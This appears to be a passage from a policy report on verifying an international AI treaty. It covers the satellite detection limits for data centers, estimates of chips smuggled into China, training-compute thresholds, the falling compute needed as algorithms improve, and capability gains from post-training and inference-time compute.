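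Projects can also stall after construction has begun, as the second phase of Fairwater did in January 2025. For a warning system, a site that opens later than expected is less dangerous than one that opens earlier. If a suspicious site opens a year late, other states gain a year, although they may have used political capital on a confrontation sooner than they needed to. Planners should therefore assume the fastest build they consider possible, which for now means about a year to reach a gigawatt and less for the first building, and add time where recent images show that construction has clearly slipped.

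Monitors also cannot forecast very far ahead. Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks likely, which in practice limits most of its forecasts to the next two or three years.

### Sites too small to see

Smaller data centers have fewer staff, leave fewer public records and look more like neighboring buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit of satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A facility of that size stands out because it needs large cooling machinery but occupies only about 2,000 square meters. Among American commercial buildings, 43 percent of those above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A data center with a tenth of the 10-megawatt facility's computing power is much harder to detect because it can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital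 or hotel.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open analysis. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that sorts satellite images into data centers and other buildings. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. The largest of the four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten regard the result as proof that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but they do not claim that it is impossible below that size.

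Detection above the limit also flags many innocent sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts. Electricity records can also mislead, because cryptocurrency mines draw the same steady load day and night as data centers. American officials have identified 137 of these mines, some as large as 500 megawatts.

Whether a detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is low enough depends on which training runs an agreement forbids. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup>, 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A facility at the detection limit, running at a quarter of its nominal speed, would reach the lowest threshold in a little over two days, the middle one in about 23 days and the highest in more than six years. A single site too small to find is therefore not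 much of a threat under a ban at 10<sup>27</sup>, but satellites would be little help in enforcing a ban at 10<sup>24</sup>. The limit will also become less adequate with time, as newer chips fit more computing into the same building and better algorithms reduce the amount that a dangerous model needs.

Deliberate concealment weakens the signal from chip purchases and construction for facilities of any size, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Spreading training across many sites also weakens it, though the largest decentralized run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of the leading models, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

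### Following the chips

Sales records can point to computing that images miss. They are also evidence of a more serious commitment than a building. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and $12 billion to the land, the building and its utilities. A company with an empty building has therefore spent less than a third of the total.

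Epoch AI has not yet traced 4.5 million of the world's leading chips to a particular company, though it attributes 1.12 million of them to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. The ceiling is high, since it is a hundred times the size at which satellites can usually detect a cluster, and one owner would need to have collected every missing chip to reach it. The records also list owners but not addresses, so inspectors may be unable to find even a traced chip.

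The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows that an audit of purchases can find a discrepancy without explaining it. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or they may have been somewhere the catalog did not cover. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many chips smugglers have taken into China in breach of American export controls, allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 went there.

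Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China. On the supply side, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter is detected. That fraction came partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. On the demand side, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, but estimates of annual sales per dealer range from about 200 to 12,000 chips.

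The supply-side estimate had a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the demand-side estimate had a median of 700,000. Combining the two gave 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing.

Other analysts have reached figures of the same order of magnitude. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, made an estimate for 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the publication ChinaTalk extended it through 2025.

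| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its demand-side method, including the range for sales per dealer, from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the dealers, all three are wrong in the same direction. They differ more on computing power than on the number of chips, mainly because Epoch AI thinks a larger share of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newest models.

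On the supply side, two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000. One is Megaspeed. In the other, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China. Those servers shipped in April and May 2025, but Epoch AI could not include the case in its count until a year later. Such evidence can correct an estimate of what a state already has, but it comes too late to warn of a purchase.

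These uncertainties also affect any estimate of China's total computing power. Epoch AI says that the reported cases equal roughly a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those sources. Adding the median smuggling estimate brings the total to about 1.9 million, while the low and high estimates bring it to 1.5 million and 2.8 million. At the high end, smuggled chips make up more than half of the total. This range doesn't account for any error in the output of Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Koopmanschap and Barten cite ownership data showing 1.12 million chips in China, close to the figure without smuggling. A government that capped Chinese computing would have to decide which of these totals to limit. None of them includes the chips abroad that Chinese companies rent, which American rules generally permit.

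AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* claims that inspectors could do far better with help from both the US and Chinese governments. It recommends, rather than predicts, an agreement under which the two countries jointly control new chips and locate existing ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the project's estimate that investigators could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centers too big to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. The blogger contributed some of the scenario's text, so the account is sympathetic.

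The figure is a forecast of what a search would find if both governments opened their records, and nobody has carried out such a search. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox gives a similar number from the same plan, that about 99 percent of AI computing sits in large data centers that a state could declare. That number describes where the chips are before anyone looks for them, not whether the owner will declare them.

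It matters even more which chips the percentage refers to. Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5 percent first to all existing chips and then to China's chips. If smuggled chips worth 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3 percent of the world's stock, the stock is about 22 million, and the remaining 1.5 percent is 330,000. If one country held all of those, it would have more than a sixth of China's estimated total of 1.9 million. But 1.5 percent of China's total is only about 28,000. A cautious planner should prepare for the larger remainder. The plan accepts some remainder because, by its calculations, a secret project with so few chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

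Subtracting the smuggled 3 percent from the chips that inspectors could find would be a mistake, because a smuggled chip may well sit in a large data center that is visible in satellite images. Investigators would then know where the chip is and be wrong only about how it got there.

### What the site will be used for

Analysts who know a data center's location, size, opening date and chip type still cannot tell whether its owner will use it to train a model, to serve users or for neither purpose. The usual measure of its computing power also depends on a guess about how it will be used. Epoch AI rates chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which it believes most large training runs use, but a site that only served users would more likely use a simpler format. The rating therefore describes the computing power the site would have if its owner used it for training.

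When the owner rents out a site, the tenant decides how to use it, and Epoch AI notes that such arrangements are often secret. Two developers may share a site, or one may replace another, without any change to the building. Some halls will be idle for a while because the chips are late or the company has paused the project.

Images of a data center become less informative after it opens. Construction changes a site from month to month, but a working data center looks much the same from year to year. The Federation of American Scientists found that the visible signs of activity may be little more than parked vehicles, which show only that staff are probably there. Drones with thermal cameras can help establish that a site is running, but a state can refuse to allow the flights.

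The Federation's other case is xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. By the Federation's account, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 on the site by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12, within its new allowance of 15. Overhead images were enough to check compliance because the turbines stand outdoors and the permit set a number. They can't show how xAI uses its chips, which are indoors and could be switched from serving users to training a new model without moving anything a camera would record.

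## Turning computing power into a capability estimate as algorithms improve

A monitor can use satellite images and sales records to estimate how much computing power a state has. But the amount needed to train a forbidden model falls over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations.

### Why computing power predicts capability

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Its average error is called the loss. Researchers who have trained many models of different sizes find that the loss falls in a regular way as they add parameters (another name for weights) and data. They call these regularities scaling laws. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a widely used version published in 2022:

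L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, but more and more slowly. If β were 0.3, for example, doubling the data would cut the last term by about a fifth, and doubling it again would remove only a fifth of what was left.

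Training takes about six operations for each parameter and token, so total compute is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

A model with 100 billion parameters (N) trained on 15 trillion tokens (D) needs about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute (C). An outsider who knows only C cannot work out N and D, but developers usually choose the combination that gives the lowest loss for their budget, so C alone is a fairly good guide to the loss.

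Governments worry about dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, which are only indirectly linked to compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is imperfect. A smooth fall in loss can come with a sudden jump in what a model can do, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. The risk also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". Compute is still especially useful for early warning because developers plan large runs carefully and can estimate the compute before they start, when there is no model to test.

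### Thresholds in laws and proposals

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks, though it may try to show that the model is harmless. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but the order was rescinded on January 20, 2025 (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*).

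Most treaty proposals would go further and forbid training above some limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found numerical limits in four, all from 2025: the draft treaty on artificial superintelligence, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

| Rule | Status | Total FLOP | Effect |
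|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10<sup>25</sup> | Extra duties for the developer |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Rescinded | 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Proposed | 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban, with monitoring from 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Proposed | 10<sup>25</sup> | Ban |
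| Miotti and colleagues | Proposed | 10<sup>27</sup> | Ban, with licenses from 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Aguirre | Proposed | 10<sup>27</sup> | Ban, with licenses from 10<sup>25</sup> |

The compute thresholds in the proposed bans differ by a factor of 1,000, partly because their proposers disagree about how much compute a dangerous model needs. A ban must also define which compute counts toward its threshold. A recital of the AI Act includes the compute used to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune the model. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as the main run. Their argument has weakened since 2024, because developers now put much more effort into the later stages of training.

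### Effective compute and the falling requirement

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of computation yields. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* combines it with the physical quantity:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If better methods let a developer reach the same capability with a third of the operations, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, measured by the older methods. If efficiency improves by a factor g every year, then the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls as follows:

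compute needed after t years = C<sub>0</sub> / g<sup>t</sup>

C<sub>0</sub> is the amount of computing power needed today to reach a given capability. An agreement that bans runs above C<sub>0</sub> and never updates that limit will therefore allow more capable models each year as algorithms improve. How quickly this happens depends on the rate of improvement, g, and estimates of g differ widely.

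| Estimate | What it covers | g per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Main training runs, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including later stages | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 or 57 | 2 to 200 around a forecast of 20 |

Ho and colleagues collected the test results of 231 language models and fitted a scaling law in which the effective amounts of data and parameters grow at a constant rate each year. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A halving time of h months means that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g = 2<sup>12/h</sup> a year, which is 2.7 here and usually rounded to 3. They also tested about 90 versions of their statistical model, and the ten best together gave a similar central figure but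 a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. The data stop in 2023 and leave out gains made after the main training run.

Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a 2025 guess of about 4 by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3 that researchers derived from the falling prices of open models.

Epoch AI reviewed published estimates of g, the factor by which algorithms improve each year, and found error bars running from about 1.1 to 300. A researcher who worked on one of the earlier estimates concedes in an essay that it assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting that assumption could make estimated progress as much as nine times slower. He still thinks 10 is the best single guess once later stages of training are included, but he expects his number to change. He gives the example of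 gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on a test of general knowledge, which implies a g of 2 to 5.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper takes a range of scores on a combined index of ten tests and records the smallest amount of training compute that any model had used to reach each score. The rate at which that amount falls gives g. The median across the scores was 16 and a weighted average was 57, but estimates for individual scores ranged from about 2 to 30,000. The researcher forecast 20 for the following year.

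Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the result. After the researcher removed them, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew the claim. His other objections stand. Developers increasingly train models to do well on these tests, and newer models often use more computing to answer questions, so a low training figure leaves out part of the computing they use. He agreed, though, that 3 was too low for this kind of progress. He forecast that by September 29, 2026, a model trained with about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would match the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model trained with about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which would be about a 13-fold reduction in a year.

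### Reaching a capability first and reaching it again

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different kinds of progress. Frontier progress is how fast better methods would improve the strongest models if compute stayed the same. Catch-up progress, which the MIRI estimate measures, is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone has reached it.

Catching up is easier because the developer of a later model knows that the goal is achievable and may know some of the methods. It can also train a smaller model on the stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities and used about 3 percent of the compute.

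Which rate matters depends on whether a model with the capability an agreement forbids already exists. If one does, and a violator can question it or steal it, the violator may need far less compute than the original developer, so a designer should plan for a catch-up rate. If none exists, the violator has no model to learn from, and the frontier rate is the better guide. In that case, however, nobody knows C<sub>0</sub> either. If governments adopt a limit before anyone reaches the dangerous level, it will erode more slowly, but they will have to guess its starting point.

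### How a forbidden run shrinks out of sight

Suppose a dangerous model needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today, and the violator wants to train it in 100 days. An H100 does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is half the speed in the 8-bit format used for the Ulanqab figures. Assume that the chips achieve 35 percent of that speed on average. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so:

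chips needed = 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.35) ≈ 33,000

Satellites can probably find a site of that size, since their practical detection limit is about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The next table gives the number of chips that would produce the same capability later.

| g per year | Basis | After 1 year | After 2 years | Falls below 10,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
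| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 17,000 | 8,300 | 21 months |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 11,000 | 3,700 | 13 months |
| 6 | Fast end of Ho and colleagues' range | 5,500 | 920 | 8 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 3,300 | 330 | 6 months |
| 16 | MIRI's median | 2,100 | 130 | 5 months |

Even at the historical rate of algorithmic progress, in little more than a year the site needed for this run would be too small for satellites to find reliably. Estimates of this rate, g, differ by a large factor, but that changes the date by only months because the site starts at just 3.3 times the detection limit.

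The result is more sensitive to the length of the run. Without any progress in algorithms, a violator with 10,000 H100s could finish the full 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 11 months. The longer run would give other states more time to respond, but only if they could detect it.

Because algorithms improve during construction, monitors should judge a new site by the compute a dangerous model is expected to need when the site opens. In the earlier example, a developer took 24 months to build its data center. At g = 3, the compute needed for the dangerous model falls to a ninth in that time, so a monitor who sees crews clearing the land should ask whether the finished site could complete about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days, which takes 3,700 H100s. A monitor who applied today's requirement would ignore any site with fewer than 33,000 H100s, and would lose the early warning from some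 sites that would be big enough by the time they opened.

### Why the formula may exaggerate

The formula applies the same g to runs of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models, putting back older design choices one at a time, and measuring how much extra compute the models needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined improvement of 21.7 times, but the measured improvement was 7.9 times.

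The experiments and published results together accounted for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, whereas Ho and colleagues' trend implies a gain of about 22,000 times over roughly a decade. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between parameters and data. Both innovations help more in larger training runs. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the older design it replaced rose from about 8 times to 29 times as they raised the target level of performance.

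They therefore replace the constant with a function of scale, f(C), so that a new method needs C/f(C) operations to match an old method that uses C. If they are right, a violator cannot shrink a dangerous run indefinitely, because the methods that save the most compute work best in large runs. Much of the measured progress would also be a by-product of growing budgets, so an agreement that capped training runs would slow g.

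This is encouraging for anyone who wants a stable threshold, but the evidence is thin. Epoch AI points out that the largest experiments used about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP and that the paper extrapolates the results to 10<sup>23</sup>. The experiments also left out gains from later stages of training and from better training data, which Epoch AI thinks explains much of the recent progress. It also notes that AI capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most gains depend on scale. The findings are a good reason to distrust the right-hand columns of the table at high values of g. A forecast that 130 chips will soon do the work of 33,000 goes far beyond anything researchers have observed, and Ho and colleagues also warn against such extrapolation.

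### Is compute still a good proxy?

Some recent models cast doubt on the link between compute and capability even among models released around the same time. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. The Chinese developer DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less compute. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was trained with 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, well below the EU's threshold, yet it was the first model in MIRI's data to reach the highest score level. Larger models may have reached that level earlier, because the data set leaves out many closed models whose training compute outsiders cannot estimate well.

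The case for using compute to estimate capability is stronger over longer periods. Ho and colleagues estimate that developers increased physical compute about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, far more than the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. They attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets. Developers with the largest runs still tend to have the strongest models, while open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail by months. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 also fit this pattern. According to Shah, many people believe that their developers used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, which suggests that more compute can still increase capability.

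Efficient models may also depend on inefficient ones. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that OpenAI could not have made GPT-5 without first spending about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on GPT-4.5. This is speculation, since OpenAI has not published the details. If it is right, monitors who looked only at the run that produced GPT-5 would underestimate the compute behind it, though noticing the earlier, larger run would have given them a warning. Compute is thus a better signal that a state is trying to reach a new capability than that it is trying to copy an existing one.

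The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude measure but think Hooker mistakes the purpose of a threshold. They think it should be a first filter that picks out, with little effort, the few models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models should then decide which safeguards they need. Other regulators use similar filters. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether contaminants exceed a set concentration before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment.

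*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives compute the same role and treats capabilities as the main trigger for safety measures, because estimates of risk itself are still unreliable. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate AI systems well, and that if the rule only requires registration, a mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork.

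Later work supports Hooker on other points. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below the threshold could match one trained above it if it is run with enough compute, a problem that training thresholds cannot solve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report, with no independent technical means of checking them.

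Heim and Koessler have the better argument about laws such as the AI Act, but their defense of compute thresholds applies less well to treaty bans. A ban uses compute to make the final decision, which they advise against in most cases. A limit set too low stops harmless projects, and one set too high permits the model that the agreement was meant to prevent. They would accept firmer rules at a threshold so high that only a few rich developers could cross it, which fits the proposals at 10<sup>27</sup> better than the one at 10<sup>24</sup>. An agreement could use compute more like a filter by requiring approval above the threshold and basing the decision on tests of earlier models and of copies saved during the run.

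### Revising the number

The EU and US rules each set a compute threshold and left officials to update it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can amend the threshold to reflect developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The US order gave the job to the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Heim and Koessler think officials should check at least every couple of months whether the threshold needs to change. They also criticize the EU's mention of hardware, because cheaper chips let more developers afford a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP but do not make the resulting model more capable.

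Officials disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall. Under the formula it should fall, but Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> and review it periodically. One argument for raising it is regulators' workload. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. A regulator that wants to concentrate on the newest and most powerful models can reasonably raise its threshold as the field advances. It could also tie the threshold to the largest model at the time, an option Heim and Koessler mention. But that would be a mistake in an agreement meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, because each larger run would raise the limit for the next one.

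A treaty body could revise the number with better data than researchers have now. To estimate g, an analyst needs each model's training compute, a measure of its capability and its date, and developers often keep the compute secret. An agreement could require developers to include all three in the declarations they already make about large runs. Every few months, the body could identify the smallest declared run that reached each of several agreed test scores. Heim and Koessler advise against writing effective compute into regulation, because experts disagree about which tests to use and developers could deliberately do badly on them. The body could avoid part of this problem by using its estimate of g only to decide when to change a threshold still set in plain FLOP. Its data would still exclude any methods that a cheating state had kept secret.

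The threshold also needs a margin for progress between reviews. If g is 10 and the body meets once a year, the threshold will be ten times too high by the end of the year. To keep a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today out of reach until the next meeting, the body would have to set the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> now. If it met every three months, a margin of about 1.8 would be enough. Frequent reviews let lawful developers train larger models at the same level of protection, but only if governments accept each new threshold promptly.

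Lowering the limit makes it harder to enforce. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP costs about $7 million, so one of 10<sup>24</sup> would cost less than $1 million, which many universities and small companies could afford. Under the example's assumptions, the smaller run would need only about 330 H100s for 100 days. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-meter container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. They cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about the power such a container needs. Far fewer draw more than 10 megawatts.

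On the same assumptions, a state could exceed any limit below about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within 100 days on a site below the satellite detection limit. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centers to fail first as FLOP limits fall. Inspectors could still follow new chips from the factory and monitor known data centers, although this would cost more as the number of possible violators grew. The main danger would then be chips that a state hid before the agreement began, and the state would need fewer of them to exceed a lower FLOP limit.

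## Allowing for gains after training and during use

A limit on training runs, even one that officials revise often, does not cover improvements to existing models. A developer can improve a finished model with post-training enhancements such as fine-tuning and tools, or use more inference-time compute each time the model runs. Monitors who know only the size of the original training run will underestimate the model's capabilities, and they need to know by how much.

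### A common unit for different gains

Post-training enhancements help with different tasks, so their benefits are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain (CEG):

CEG = C′ / C

C is the compute that went into training the original model. C′ is the compute a developer would need to train a model that performs as well without the enhancement as the original does with it. If a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP learns to use a calculator and then matches an ordinary model trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the gain is 5.

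Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound on the gain. For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20. The fine-tuning used only about 0.1 percent of Toolformer's original training compute. Most of the enhancements in the review had gains above 5.

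Gains made after training or during use usually apply to a narrow range of tasks. One method of fine-tuning on human preferences improved instruction following as much as training with more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but it gave no improvement on many other language tests. A monitor should therefore not treat a model with a gain of 5 as equal in every respect to one trained with five times the compute.

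Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applies the measure to reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. It fits a curve to the training compute and test scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, the gains ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10, although the extra training had probably added less than 20 percent to the compute.

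That estimate rests on few data points and on guesses about which older model each reasoning model came from. Experiments can measure the gain more directly. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares the compute needed to train a small version of GPT-2 to the same loss with and without particular design changes. But these experiments tested improvements to the main training run, so they do not test the estimate for reasoning models.

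### How models improve without a new large run

In **reinforcement learning**, a model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens whatever led to success. This method produced the first reasoning models and can be applied to an existing model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, or 3.75 percent of the compute for the main training run. A cluster of 500 chips could do that in a little over eight days.

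The growing effort on this stage helps explain why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI concentrated on scaling up the later training of a smaller model. Reinforcement learning also favors developers that already have large models. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that, among models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters trained on mathematics, the larger ones learned more from the same compute. A large past training run is therefore a reason to expect further gains, even if the developer never starts another.

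**Longer reasoning** improves a model's performance by using more tokens on a task. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its reasoning successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and attributed about half of the gain to extra training and half to longer thinking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since given six models from 2025 and 2026 the same software and let them use far more tokens than the usual limits allow (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*).

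| Test | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The margins of error around the two large gains are almost as wide as the gains, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks. AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in simulated attacks on computer networks improved results by up to 59 percent, and the results had not leveled off. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that on shorter tasks, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. About 8 percent of these tasks were solved only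 between 10 million and 50 million tokens, at an average cost of around $10 a run.

**Many attempts with selection** means the model tries a task several times and a program picks the best answer. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026), an independent researcher, combined existing commercial models, without training any, to solve visual puzzles that people find easy. His system produced up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle, and other copies of a model compared the reasoning behind them. The system cost $38.99 per puzzle and solved 72.9 percent of the puzzles, compared with 54.2 percent for the best single model.

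Making several attempts and choosing one works only as well as the selection. In *SWE-World* (2026), choosing among eight attempts at software repairs raised a model's score from 55.0 to 68.2 percent, but two other selection programs raised it only to about 59.5. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on varied tasks and found that they often produced a correct answer but failed to pick it out. Longer runs also stopped helping after a point, and sometimes a model ended with a wrong answer after reaching the correct one earlier.

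**Agents working in parallel** divide a task or share their findings. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as searching the web or running code. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents posted findings to a shared, searchable store. Increasing the number of agents from 1 to 16 raised a small model's score on a difficult web-research test from 38.1 to 65.3 percent.

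Running more agents in parallel does not always help, though, and the effect depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 set-ups with the same total compute. Groups did up to 80.8 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but up to 70 percent worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), groups did worse than one agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons.

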